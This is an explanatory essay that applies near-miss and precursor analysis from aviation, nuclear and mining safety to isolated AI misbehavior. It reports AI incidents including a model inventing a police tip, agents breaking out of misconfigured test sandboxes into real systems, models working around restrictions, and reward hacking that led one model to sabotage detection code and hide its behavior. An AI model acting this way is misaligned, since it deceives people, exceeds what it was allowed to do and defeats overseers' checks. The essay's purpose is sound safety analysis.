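# Near Misses and Precursor Events in Safety Engineering as a Model for Isolated AI Misbehavior

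## What a near miss is, and what one AI misbehavior might show

A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not, because of a safeguard or luck. Engineers in aviation, nuclear power, spaceflight and the chemical industry collect and study near misses because the worst accidents in these industries are too rare to provide enough evidence and too destructive to wait for. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI systems had taken unauthorized actions, in many cases with little damage. These disclosures raised the question of whether the engineers' reasoning applies to AI.

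In October 1974, a United Airlines crew approaching Dulles Airport, near Washington, misunderstood its approach instructions and narrowly avoided a mountain. The crew reported the event after landing, and the airline alerted its own pilots, but there was no channel for alerting pilots at other airlines. Six weeks later, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood its instructions in a similar way, descended too early in bad weather and hit the same mountain, killing everyone on board. The National Academy of Engineering's *The Accident Precursors Project* (2004), which summarizes a workshop on how industries learn from warnings, recounts both flights.

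The AI case is smaller. On July 18, 2026, during a test, an Anthropic model called Claude Haiku 4.5 was making up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and then performing them. One page belonged to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. Claude filled in the tip form with what *Anthropic's Claude AI fabricates eyewitness account* (Sinkewicz, 2026) describes as an invented eyewitness account. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police didn't know about the tip until Anthropic told them in October. They then found it in the site's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to them.

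The later crash makes it plain that the United flight was a warning. No accident has followed the false tip, so it is much less clear what the tip was a warning of, if anything.

### The engineers' terms, in one small case

On August 31, 1982, staff at the Calvert Cliffs nuclear plant in Maryland were testing a backup pump when a nut worked loose, a pin came out of the linkage that controls the pump, and the pump became unusable. They repaired it in about 45 minutes, checked the same nuts on the other backup pumps, and found them tight. An analysis for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) still included a calculation for this event, and the case is simple enough to introduce most of the vocabulary.

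A hazard is a condition that can lead to harm. Here the hazard is the reactor core's heat, which continues after shutdown and can melt the fuel if nothing removes it. A barrier is anything meant to stop a hazard from causing harm, and the backup pump was one of several. The nut was a latent condition, which is an existing weakness that goes unnoticed until other events expose it. The psychologist James Reason pictured barriers as slices of Swiss cheese. *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* explains that each slice has holes that open and close, and that harm follows when the holes happen to line up. Reason's latent failures also include flawed designs and bad management decisions, which can remain in a system for years.

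An initiating event is a disturbance that the barriers must keep from becoming an accident. Sattison (2004), in *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment*, lists the four that the NRC's first models covered: loss of the main water supply that carries heat away, loss of outside electrical power, a small coolant leak, and a broken steam line. Calvert Cliffs had a milder disturbance on August 22, nine days before the test, when the plant tripped, or shut down abruptly. The analysts assumed that the pump was already out of action that day and worked out what else would have had to go wrong for an accident to occur. Each answer is an accident sequence, an ordered chain from an initiating event through failed barriers to a defined harm. In the sequence that contributed most, the reactor fails to shut down when it should, and then the backup water supply fails.

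None of that happened, and much of it would have had to happen to cause an accident. The loose nut was therefore a precursor but not a near miss. A precursor is an observed event or condition that forms part of a path to a defined accident and would have completed that path had further failures occurred. The event would have been a near miss if, on August 22, the main water supply had failed, every other backup pump had failed too, and the operators had started the last pump minutes before the fuel would have been damaged. One more failure would then have completed the sequence. The National Academy of Engineering's *A Note on Definitions* (2004) makes roughly the same distinction, describing a near miss as an almost complete progression toward an accident, with one event missing, and therefore as a particularly severe kind of precursor.

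A precursor can be a condition rather than an event. The NRC also analyzes periods when equipment was degraded but no initiating event occurred. Other organizations define precursors differently, and the National Academy of Engineering warned that a precise definition of a reportable precursor may be impossible for new or immature technologies.

AI is such a technology, and its definitions vary. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2025) adopt a scheme close to the engineers', in which a situation exposes a hazard in the system and leads to either a near miss or a harm event. The law is mostly narrower. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, point out that the European Union's AI Act defines a "serious incident" by harm that has occurred, whereas the public AI Incident Database also accepts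 "near harm". California's SB 53 covers one kind of event even if no harm has occurred, in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. The false police tip would probably fall outside both laws.

### Possible, how close, how often

When people ask how worrying a single alarming event is, they are asking three questions at once: whether the harmful path is possible, how close this event came to harm, and how often such events will happen. The following sections treat these questions separately because evidence that settles one may have no bearing on the other two.

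An existence proof, as used here, is a single observation that shows a behavior is possible without showing how often it occurs. The United crew's mistake was an existence proof that pilots could misread those approach instructions. Engineers value such events because they can reveal a way of failing that was missing from their risk models. Anthropic has given a similar reason for publishing case studies of misbehaving agents: once developers can point to an agent altering records or hiding a code change, they can measure similar failures and build safeguards against them. But an existence proof covers only the steps that actually occurred. The Philadelphia case proves that Claude Haiku 4.5 can submit an invented tip to a police website, but not that such a tip can reach a detective or that a detective would act on it.

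How close an event came to an accident depends on which barriers remained. Engineers express this closeness as a conditional accident probability, the probability that the accident would have followed given what was observed. In nuclear work, they calculate it with event trees, diagrams used to multiply the chances of each barrier working or failing. In aviation, closeness is often more intuitive. *Understanding Accident Precursors* (2004) notes that people in air transport share an understanding of a near miss from experience, such as two aircraft almost colliding. An AI agent acting on a web page has no such visible distance from harm. The July 18 incident was far from harm if the police site reliably discards invented tips, but much closer if this one landed in spam by luck, and the harmless outcome is consistent with either. The National Academy of Engineering says precursors without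 accidents are inherently ambiguous, since the precursor is evidence of risk and the absence of an accident is evidence of safety.

Frequency requires a denominator, which engineers call exposure: the number of opportunities for the event to occur, such as flights, reactor-years or attempts by an AI model. Neither opening story comes with one. It would take a count of the crews that flew that approach without trouble, or of the web pages that Haiku handled properly, before anyone could state a rate. The United flight is also famous because of what came six weeks later, and near misses that nothing followed are much less likely to enter the literature. A reader who learns about warnings mainly from the histories of disasters will therefore overestimate how often a warning precedes a disaster. (Heinrich's triangle, an old rule of thumb, tries to get from counts of minor events to the number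 of serious ones.)

Either answer can also be alarming while the other is reassuring. Loose nuts might be common across an industry and almost never cause an accident, while one very close call might depend on a coincidence that will not recur for decades.

### Models, runs and test environments

A language model is a program that takes in text and computes a probability for each possible next fragment. Software usually picks one fragment at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. The same input can therefore produce different outputs. In a long task the differences compound, because each choice becomes part of the input for later ones.

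A model becomes an agent when other software uses its output to operate tools, for instance to run code, open a web page or submit a form, and feeds the results back to it as input. A run is one complete attempt by a model at one task, and a transcript is the written record of a run. Fortune (2026) similarly describes evaluation runs as individual test sessions with a set task and a log of the model's actions. A model's behavior can differ from run to run. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) states that Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs in a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body. Someone who picked one transcript at random would have had a 79% chance of seeing no unsanctioned actions.

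Developers train these models partly by reward. The model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and training adjusts the model's weights, its internal numbers, to make high-scoring behavior more likely. The score only approximates what the designers want. Reward hacking is earning a good score in a way they did not intend, as when a model that should repair a program edits the tests so that the broken program passes. This differs from a nut shaken loose by vibration because training may have made the unwanted behavior more likely.

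Developers test models before and after release in sandboxes, computer environments meant to be isolated from everything outside. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* distinguishes two ways this isolation can fail. In a sandbox escape, the model exploits a flaw to reach systems that should be inaccessible. In a misconfiguration, someone has left a way out open, and the model uses it. Many of the disputed events come from cybersecurity tests, where the model's task is to break into a simulated system and breaking into a system outside the simulation is an intrusion.

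Finally, one set of weights runs as many identical copies. At Calvert Cliffs, the tight nuts on the other pumps were reassuring. Checking another copy of the same model cannot provide that reassurance, because the copy has the same weights and differs only in its input and random draws. Copies also accumulate runs quickly, and conduct with a one in 100,000 chance per run should occur about ten times in a million runs. Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem whether repeated occurrences of the same failure count as one incident or many.

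### An odd situation or a standing hazard

The meaning of "misbehavior" is contested. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) reserves the word for cases in which a model intentionally pursues goals contrary to its developer's intentions, and separates these from bugs and capability failures. Because intent is hard to infer from one transcript, a safer definition covers any action outside what developers or users authorized and leaves open the disputed question of its cause.

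One side sees an isolated misbehavior as an artifact of an odd situation, and several recent incidents fit that description. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real systems. The models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet. They also ran without the safeguards that ship with released models. In other cases, the task itself was flawed. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026), an audit of 22 cases, cites OpenAI's statement that impossible tasks contributed to its incident. It also cites runs at AISI in which a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude that no solution existed. AISI's researchers were unsure how far the agent believed its surroundings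 were fictional, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

If a model had good reason to think it was in a game, its actions there may reveal little about how it behaves in ordinary use, and the obvious remedy is to fix the test environment. McKerchar, writing for the security company Sophos, took a related view of OpenAI's case and called it "more of a containment story than an attacker story".

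The other side sees the event as a sign of a standing hazard. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, argue that people commonly mistake disasters such as Chernobyl and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger for freak accidents, when the hazards were well known beforehand and organizations failed to act on them. Latent conditions also normally come to light in unusual circumstances, so the oddness of a situation is a weak reason to dismiss what happened in it. The circumstances were not that rare either, since in 19 of the 22 audited cases an environment meant to be isolated had an open route to the outside.

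Claude also misbehaved in somewhat consistent ways. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups a further set of cases into four categories, including submitting sensitive forms on real websites and working around a token or fee that protected data. The company traced most of these cases to what it calls persistence, in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping. Because this tendency appears in such different tasks, one badly built test is unlikely to explain it. Anthropic rates these cases as much less severe than the intrusions, however, and their real-world impact as minimal.

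The two sides can agree on every line of a transcript but differ over which features of the situation caused the behavior and how often those features will occur outside tests. Kroll and colleagues complicate the choice by treating safety as a property of the whole system, including the organization that runs it, rather than of the model alone. On that view, a misconfigured sandbox is part of the hazard rather than an alternative explanation for it. This seems right, but it leaves open whether the same model would behave similarly in a properly built environment, which matters a great deal to anyone deciding whether to use it.

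Repeating the event may not settle the question. Anthropic put two newer models through a simulated copy of one of its incidents. Both took harmful actions substantially less often than the original model had, though still at what the company called "concerning rates". In every case, the model did so only after stating that the environment was simulated. Someone who favors the odd-situation reading can take that statement as the explanation. Others can reply that the models in the original incidents also had instructions describing a simulation, and the systems they broke into were real.

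## Counting minor events: Heinrich's triangle and incident databases

When people cannot agree on what a single event means, they can count similar events instead. Safety managers have counted minor accidents for almost a century, on the theory that a workplace with many of them is likely to have a major one. If the theory also held for AI, a developer could estimate the risk of serious misbehavior from the number of minor incidents, without agreeing on what any one transcript means.

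### Heinrich's ratio and his claim about causes

Herbert Heinrich had access to many accident records through his job at the Travelers Insurance Company, an American insurer. In *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931), he estimated that of 330 accidents of the same kind happening to the same person, 300 would cause no injury, 29 a minor injury and one a major injury. These numbers form what people now call the safety triangle, with the major injury at the top and the harmless accidents at the bottom. Yorio and Moore (2018), in *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich’s Safety Triangle*, put the number of incidents behind the estimate at about 50,000. Heinrich's data are unavailable, so nobody can verify the ratio.

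Heinrich used "major" for any injury reported to an insurer or a state compensation office, so a broken arm could qualify. Later users often put a death at the top of the triangle, a much stronger claim than his figures support.

In 1969 Frank Bird, who also worked for an insurer, calculated a new ratio from about 1.75 million accidents at 297 companies. For each serious injury he found 10 minor injuries, 30 accidents that damaged property and 600 incidents with no visible injury or damage. The figure of 600 came from long interviews with workers, since companies had few written records of such incidents.

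Heinrich also claimed that small and large accidents have the same causes, and that the severity of the outcome depends largely on luck. This is now known as the common-cause hypothesis. Someone who slips on an oily floor may keep their balance, bruise an elbow or fracture their skull. Cleaning up the oil prevents all three outcomes, so a company can prevent deaths by investigating slips.

The ratio and the causal claim are easy to confuse, but either can be true without the other. Suppose a construction company has 900 strained backs and 100 falls from scaffolds every year, and one fall in 100 is fatal. It has a steady ratio of 1,000 accidents to one death, although strained backs never kill anyone. If better lifting equipment prevents half of the strains, the company will have 550 accidents a year and still one death. If better guardrails prevent half of the falls instead, accidents will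 drop only to 950 a year, but deaths will be halved to one every two years.

The causal claim holds for the falls in this example, since the same loose guardrail can lead to a bruise or a death. But the same ratio need not apply to falls everywhere, because a fall from ten meters is more often fatal than a fall from two.

### Testing the triangle

Fred Manuele, a safety consultant, argued in 2011 that reducing the number of minor accidents does not reduce severe ones in proportion, and that severe accidents often happen with no earlier sign among the minor ones. US injury figures partly support his argument. *Preventing Serious Injuries & Fatalities*, an article by Martin and Black for the American Society of Safety Professionals, reports that the rate of nonfatal recordable injuries fell by 34% over ten years while the rate of fatal injuries fell by only 12.5%.

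Martin and Black looked for an explanation at seven multinational companies, in industries ranging from ore mining to food service. They analyzed 1,028 cases from 2008 and 2009 in a workforce of about a million people. Minor injuries were more common than serious ones, as Heinrich had said, but the ratio varied from company to company.

The researchers then read descriptions of individual cases and judged whether the same exposure, if repeated, could realistically kill or seriously injure someone. An ordinary injury log records a foot broken by stepping on a rock in the parking lot the same way as a foot broken under a forklift, though only the second worker may have been close to death. By this test, 21% of all reported cases had the potential to be serious. Among the nonserious injuries, the share ranged from 10% at one company to 36% at another.

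The potentially serious cases also seemed to have different causes. In a sample of 90 cases, breakdowns in lifesaving programs, such as the rules for working at heights, accounted for 42% of the 55 serious or potentially serious cases and none of the 35 others. Human factors unconnected with those rules accounted for 11% of the serious or potentially serious cases and 74% of the others.

Part of this contrast comes from the method. Companies write lifesaving rules for the activities most likely to kill people, so a case that involves one of those rules will usually look potentially fatal to a reviewer. The study's statistical model classified 78% of 457 cases correctly, but 70% of the cases were potentially serious, so always guessing "serious" would have scored 70%. The study makes a more convincing case that most minor injuries come from activities that seldom kill anyone.

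Yorio and Moore, of the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, ran a much larger test using records from 27,446 US mines that operated between 2000 and 2012. They examined whether accidents at a mine in one year predicted a death there the next year. Their near misses were dangerous events that mines must report even when nobody gets hurt, including unplanned roof falls, explosions and persistent fires.

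The table gives the results as odds ratios. A ratio of 1.10 means that, for each additional event of that kind, the odds of a death at the mine in the following year were 10% higher.

| Event in the previous year | Number of events | Odds ratio on its own | Odds ratio after allowing for hours worked and other events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanently disabling injury | 1,613 | 6.63 | 1.37 |
| Injury with lost or restricted days | 99,643 | 1.10 | 1.01 (not significant) |
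| Other reportable injury | 47,643 | 1.19 | 1.01 (not significant) |
| Reportable event without injury | 22,140 | 1.08 | 1.02 |

Each kind of event predicted deaths when considered on its own. Much of this was an effect of size, because mines where people work more hours tend to have more accidents of every severity. After Yorio and Moore adjusted for hours worked and the other kinds of event, disabling injuries predicted deaths much less strongly, and ordinary injuries no longer predicted them. Near misses still did, but only slightly. Mines had deaths in 668 of roughly 200,000 years of operation, or about one in 300. A 2% increase in the odds raises that to about one in 294.

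Yorio and Moore speculate that the harmless events predicted deaths, unlike ordinary injuries, because these events had more in common with fatal accidents. About three quarters of them were falls of rock from a mine's roof or working face, which could easily have killed someone standing underneath. This fits Martin and Black's argument that potential severity matters more than actual severity.

The mine data do not support a fixed ratio. Yorio and Moore estimated that about 83 near misses had the same effect as one disabling injury. But odds ratios multiply rather than add, so their figures imply about 25 near misses, or about 16 after the adjustments. They also found that the triangle depended on how they measured severity, and was clearer when they grouped mines by total working days lost to injury. However, they chose the cut-offs for those groups after trying several, which makes the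 pattern less persuasive.

Heinrich's defenders can give up the ratio and keep the claim that minor and serious accidents share causes. Wright and van der Schaaf compared near misses, accidents with damage and accidents with injuries on British railways, and found that only three of 21 types of cause differed significantly in frequency across the three groups. But Saloniemi and Oksanen found distinct causes for accidents of different severity. Defenders can also reply that Heinrich wrote about accidents of the same kind, so showing that strained backs don't predict explosions does not refute him. Martin and Black supply some evidence for this reply. They judged that interviews or observation could have revealed the precursors in 87% of 55 serious or potentially serious cases. However, they made that judgment after the events, when precursors are much easier to recognize.

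On the whole, the evidence favors a restricted version of Heinrich's theory, in which near misses provide some information about accidents that would follow the same path but very little about accidents in general.

The explosion at BP's Texas City refinery in March 2005 shows why the restriction matters. Operators restarting a unit overfilled a tower with flammable liquid, which overflowed into a blowdown drum and out of its stack. The vapor ignited, killing 15 people and injuring 180. The US Chemical Safety Board found that relying on the refinery's low rate of personal injuries had given BP a false picture of the safety of its processes. Between 1994 and 2004, the same blowdown system had eight serious incidents, and in six of them it released a cloud of vapor at or near ground level that could have exploded if ignited. These six were near misses for almost the same accident, but a count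 of cuts and sprains would not have included them. Martin and Black's count would not have helped either, because they deliberately left out fires and explosions that killed several people.

### Who reports, and why

In the mine study, mines reported more than four times as many injuries with lost or restricted workdays as events without injury, the reverse of what the triangle predicts. This is probably because mines have to report most injuries but only a short list of events that injure no one. For example, the database doesn't include a fall if the worker trips and gets up unhurt.

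Any count of reports has this problem, because it is a product of three quantities:

number of reports = opportunities × events per opportunity × share of events that someone reports

Only the number of events per opportunity measures danger. If a publicity campaign persuades pilots to report one mistake in five instead of one in ten, reports will double while flying stays just as safe.

The share of minor events that people report depends on what they stand to lose by reporting. Wei and Heim cite research showing that fear of identification and reprisal is a main reason people stay silent, even in systems that promise anonymity. A bonus for low accident figures also discourages reporting, because workers can earn it by keeping quiet as well as by being careful.

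Definitions also affect the share. Some US states exempted the theft of encrypted data from their breach-reporting rules. According to a study that Wei and Heim describe, companies then failed to report thefts in which the attacker had also taken the encryption key, which made the encryption useless. Consumer complaints about data breaches fell 13.1% in states that closed the loophole.

Aviation has tried to make reporting less risky for the people who do it. The United crew that narrowly missed the mountain near Dulles had no channel like the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which dates from 1975. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others send ASRS reports to the space agency NASA, which has no power to punish them. NASA removes identifying details, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which does have that power, generally cannot use the reports for enforcement unless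 they involve accidents or crimes. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can also usually avoid a fine or suspension, even if the FAA learns about the violation another way.

The system has received more than two million reports, and Wei and Heim credit it with revealing hazards that no other source had shown. But the leniency that attracts reports also affects which events pilots report. Pilots who stray from an assigned altitude know that radar may have recorded it, so they have a much stronger personal reason to file a report than pilots who notice a confusing chart but make no mistake.

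The ASRS therefore lacks a usable denominator. The number of flights is public, but nobody knows what share of events leads to a report, so the number of reports is at best a minimum for the number of events. A rise in reports about one airport might mean that crews there are making more mistakes, or that one airline has started encouraging its pilots to file reports. NASA accordingly warns against using the database to infer how common a problem is.

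The missing denominator matters much less when a report is used to show that a problem exists. A single credible report of a misread chart, for example, may be reason enough to redraw it. Reporting is also much more complete for some kinds of event. One study that Wei and Heim cite estimated that the FAA's reporting systems captured 91% of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife.

Other industries have found the ASRS hard to copy. The Federal Railroad Administration set up a similar program, which NASA also runs, but only 23 of about 800 American railroads joined. Some later withdrew because they thought it was ineffective.

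### What AI incident databases count

Shrishak, a technology-policy researcher at the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, has proposed a voluntary, confidential and non-punitive system for reporting AI near misses, based on the one used in aviation. Wei and Heim doubt that the aviation approach would transfer easily, because AI companies compete fiercely and guard technical details, the industry has almost no labor unions to help run such programs, and one general-purpose AI model can cause harm in many different industries.

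For now, the public record consists mainly of news stories. The AI Incident Database, a nonprofit project, began in November 2020. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) reports that by October 2025 the database contained more than 1,200 incidents of harm or near misses, 279 of them new that year. The rise could reflect more dangerous systems, wider use or greater interest among journalists, and the count alone does not show which.

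Hoffmann warns that the mix of incidents in the database may not match the mix in the world, because journalists prefer events that attract attention or fit a current debate. The entries also vary in scope, since one may describe a single event while another covers a news story that combined many.

Because the database depends on the press, it is most likely to omit near misses. A person harmed by an AI system can complain, sue or call a reporter. When an agent tries something dangerous inside a company and a filter blocks it, there is no victim, and people outside the company may never hear of it. The database probably has a reasonable sample of the most newsworthy harms but very little of the triangle's wide base, which Bird had to reconstruct from interviews.

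The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) uses different terms, which *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) quotes. An "AI incident" is an event that directly or indirectly leads to harm, such as injury, disruption of critical infrastructure or a violation of human rights. An "AI hazard" is an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to an incident. This is broader than the engineers' sense of a hazard as a condition, and it covers near misses, precursors and latent conditions. If one last check stopped an agent from deleting a hospital's records, that would be an AI hazard, but a chatbot with a weak filter that nobody has yet exploited might be one too. A count that includes both is hard to interpret.

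The databases also lack the information needed to test the common-cause claim, that small and large AI incidents have the same causes. Ezell and colleagues say that identifying an incident's causes requires records of what the agent did, documentation of the system and details of the tools it used. Public databases rarely have any of these, partly because they rely on voluntary submissions and the records may be sensitive. A press report can establish that an agent wiped a customer's files, but it seldom shows whether the agent misread its instructions, received bad information from a tool or ignored a restriction it had understood.

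### What the law requires developers to report

Governments can make companies disclose events that journalists would never discover. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to report any "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If they find that an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

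The text of the law in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) lists four kinds of critical safety incident, three of which require harm. Two are unauthorized access to a model's weights and loss of control of a model, when either results in death or bodily injury. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk, which is broadly a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. According to *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*, the condition of death or bodily injury was a late amendment. Developers have to report an event without harm only if it falls under the fourth kind, which covers models that deceive their developer.

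SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, whether or not they are on sale, and a report must state whether the incident involved internal use. Even so, when OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, the state concluded that the event did not meet the reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

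OpenAI then asked California to strengthen the law. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company wants developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for potential serious incidents. These would include conduct that "could bypass" another organization's security controls and compromise its confidential information. The word "could" is probably the most important part of the request, because it would cover some near misses. Extending the law to unreleased models may matter less, because SB 53 already covers many of them. However, a model early in training may not yet have passed the computing threshold.

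New York and Illinois have also passed laws that require developers to report critical safety incidents, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Ziosi (2026) writes in *Trust but Verify* that California still needs to secure better information on serious incidents, among other things.

California exempts companies' individual reports from its public records law, and from 2027 its Office of Emergency Services will publish only an annual summary of anonymous, combined information. The ASRS also protects identities, but it publishes the accounts, so an outsider can read how a mistake developed. Other developers would learn very little from a yearly total about what to fix.

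The European Union's AI Act has two separate duties to report serious incidents, meaning incidents that have led to harm. Article 73 covers high-risk AI systems, while Article 55 requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to report to the EU's AI Office, according to draft guidance from the European Commission (2025). The Article 55 duty begins only when a company places the model on the market, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI attributed most of the Hugging Face intrusion to an internal research model that it had never released, so the duty may not have applied to that model.

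Companies that sign a voluntary code of practice agree to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days and serious harm to someone's health within 15, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025). The deadlines apply even if the company only has reasonable grounds to suspect that its model caused the harm. Reports must include the chain of events and a root cause analysis, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). In *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the law firm act legal reads these commitments as applying throughout a model's life, including before release. If that is right, the code goes further than the Act on unreleased models, but it still requires reports only for serious incidents.

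Researchers would need the same kind of causal detail about harmless events to compare them with harmful ones. Neither California nor the EU requires developers to report near misses in general, so the official record will include the serious incidents at the top of the triangle but lack most of the minor events at its base.

### Petty reward hacks and grave acts

Developers can count many minor misbehaviors, such as reward hacks in which a model copies an expected answer into its code. One worry is that a model that often does this will eventually do something serious, such as breaking into another company's systems or sabotaging a safety check.

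Heinrich's ratio doesn't help here because it concerned injuries to workers and varies even between companies with similar jobs. Nobody appears to have published a comparable ratio for AI models over a known number of runs. The causal claim is more promising, because training gives small and large misbehavior a possible common source. In its account of the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI acknowledged that training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment when the proper tools failed. The Next Web reports that one agent used a security flaw to read the program it was supposed to recreate, copied the answer and received a reward for completing the task. This makes it plausible, but doesn't prove, that the same habit led to the larger intrusion.

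Some experimental evidence suggests a connection. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, then used reinforcement learning to train it on tasks where those methods worked. Around the time the model learned to cheat, its behavior also worsened on tests unrelated to those tasks. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time.

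A second result from the same work is evidence against using the number of hacks to measure danger. The researchers repeated the training but told the model that cheating was acceptable in this setting. It still cheated almost all the time, but its wider misbehavior fell by 75% to 90%. Two models can therefore have nearly the same number of minor hacks and very different chances of doing something serious. The difference seems to come from what the model learns from cheating, which a count of hacks does not measure.

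It would be better to count only the petty hacks that would cause serious harm if the model repeated them with wider access or weaker barriers, following Martin and Black's method. Copying an expected answer into a program usually wouldn't count, just as a strained back wouldn't. Using a password that someone left in a file, or switching off a log, would count even if it did no harm. Reviewers would disagree about some cases, but Martin and Black reported more than 90% agreement after writing down their rules.

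Researchers could test whether either count predicts anything by copying the design of the mine study. They would record each model's minor hacks during one period and its grave acts during the next, then adjust for the number of runs and the kinds of task. Developers have an advantage over NASA because they can keep a transcript of every run and so know the total number of runs.

AI developers have far fewer independent cases, however. Yorio and Moore studied 27,446 mines with different managers, equipment and geology, and still found only 668 mine-years with a death. A developer may have a few dozen model versions, many of which share most of their training. A million runs of one model are closer to one busy mine than to a million mines. They can give a precise estimate of how that model behaves, but little evidence about whether models with more petty hacks are generally more dangerous.

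Experiments are more practical. A developer could train two copies of a model from the same starting point, one on tasks with exploitable graders and the other on tasks with repaired graders, and then test both for serious misbehavior. If repairing the graders reduced both minor and serious misbehavior, that would be good evidence of a common cause, and the experiment would need two models rather than thousands. The developer would also learn whether the repair was worth making, which a correlation cannot show.

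Developers will be tempted to train models to reduce whatever they count. Ezell and colleagues cite an experiment in which penalizing a model for reasoning about reward hacking could lead it to hide the behavior. Similarly, a company that rewards low injury figures risks encouraging workers to hide injuries. A useful count of petty hacks would therefore have to come from the actions in the transcripts, such as files changed and commands run, rather than from what the model wrote about its intentions.

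## Investigating single events in aviation and spaceflight

Accident investigators usually have only one event, which is too few to estimate a rate. They look instead for a mechanism, the chain of causes that turned an ordinary flight into an emergency. They reconstruct the sequence, work out what failed and why, check which other aircraft have the same weakness, and recommend a change to all of them.

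A single event is very weak evidence of how often such events happen. A standard 95% confidence interval for the average number over the same amount of flying runs from about 0.025 to 5.6, a more than 200-fold range. A proposed mechanism helps because investigators can check each link in it using evidence that doesn't come from accidents. For example, they can push on a door handle to measure the force and look up how many aircraft have that handle.

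### The DC-10 cargo door

On June 12, 1972, American Airlines Flight 96 was climbing out of Detroit with 67 people on board when its rear cargo door blew off near Windsor, Ontario. Air rushed out of the cargo hold, and the pressure still in the cabin above pushed the cabin floor down into the hold. The cables that controlled the tail and the rear engine ran through the floor beams, so the collapse cut some of them and jammed others. The pilots had no rudder and very sluggish pitch control, but they got back to Detroit, and nobody suffered more than minor injuries.

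The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, traced the failure to the loading ramp. Its report, *American Airlines, Inc., McDonnell Douglas DC-10-10, N103AA, Near Windsor, Ontario, Canada* (1973), explains that an electric motor had left the door's latches slightly short of fully closed. Closing an outside handle slid a pin behind each latch, and if the latches were not fully closed, the pins would not fit and the handle should not have moved. When the handle wouldn't close with normal force, the ramp agent used his knee. A small vent door operated by the same handle ended up crooked. The agent pointed this out to a mechanic, who approved the aircraft for departure. The cockpit warning light for an unsecured door never came on.

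The manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas, then tested the mechanism. About 120 pounds of force closed the handle without the pins in place and bent a tube far enough to touch the switch that turned off the warning light. One hard push could therefore disable both the lock and the alarm, which had looked like separate barriers.

This test allowed investigators to generalize from a single flight, because the result applied to any DC-10 with the same door, regardless of the agent or airport. Three operators had already reported that the latch motors sometimes failed. Thirteen days before the accident, McDonnell Douglas had recommended heavier wiring to fix this, but it described the consequence of the failures as flight delays. Compliance was voluntary, and American had not yet made the change.

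On July 6, the NTSB recommended two changes. One would make it physically impossible to close the handle unless the pins were engaged. The other would add vents between the cabin and the hold, so that a sudden loss of pressure below would put less load on the floor. The vents would help no matter why a door opened, so they were a useful precaution in case the investigators had missed something about the latches.

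The FAA replied the next day that airlines were checking the doors every 100 flight hours and would make the manufacturer's modifications within 300 hours. It said complete venting might not be feasible. According to Design News' *Designed for Disaster* (2009), an FAA regional office had begun preparing a mandatory order (an airworthiness directive). The head of the FAA then spoke to the president of McDonnell Douglas's Douglas division, and the agency relied on the company's service bulletins instead.

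On March 3, 1974, a Turkish Airlines DC-10 lost the same door about ten minutes after leaving Paris. It crashed 77 seconds later, killing all 346 people on board. *Accident to the McDonnell Douglas DC10 registered TC-JAV operated by Turkish Airlines*, a summary by the French accident investigation bureau (BEA), states that the modifications made after the earlier accident were insufficient and that this aircraft had received only some of them.

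The door in Paris was also easier to close wrongly. The FAA's account of the crash describes tests on a door in the same condition, in which the vent door closed without excessive force because the lock tube was incorrectly adjusted. The 120 pounds in the Windsor report came from one door, and other doors could need less force to close wrongly, so the figure might have falsely reassured readers who knew that few people push a handle that hard.

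The safe landing at Windsor also depended more on luck than it seemed to. A later BEA history attributes the different outcomes to the load on the floor, which was light at Windsor and heavy near Paris. The part of the floor that gave way at Windsor was under an unoccupied lounge. In a passage reproduced by the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives, the French investigators concluded that all of these risks had been evident since Windsor.

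### Which other aircraft share the mechanism

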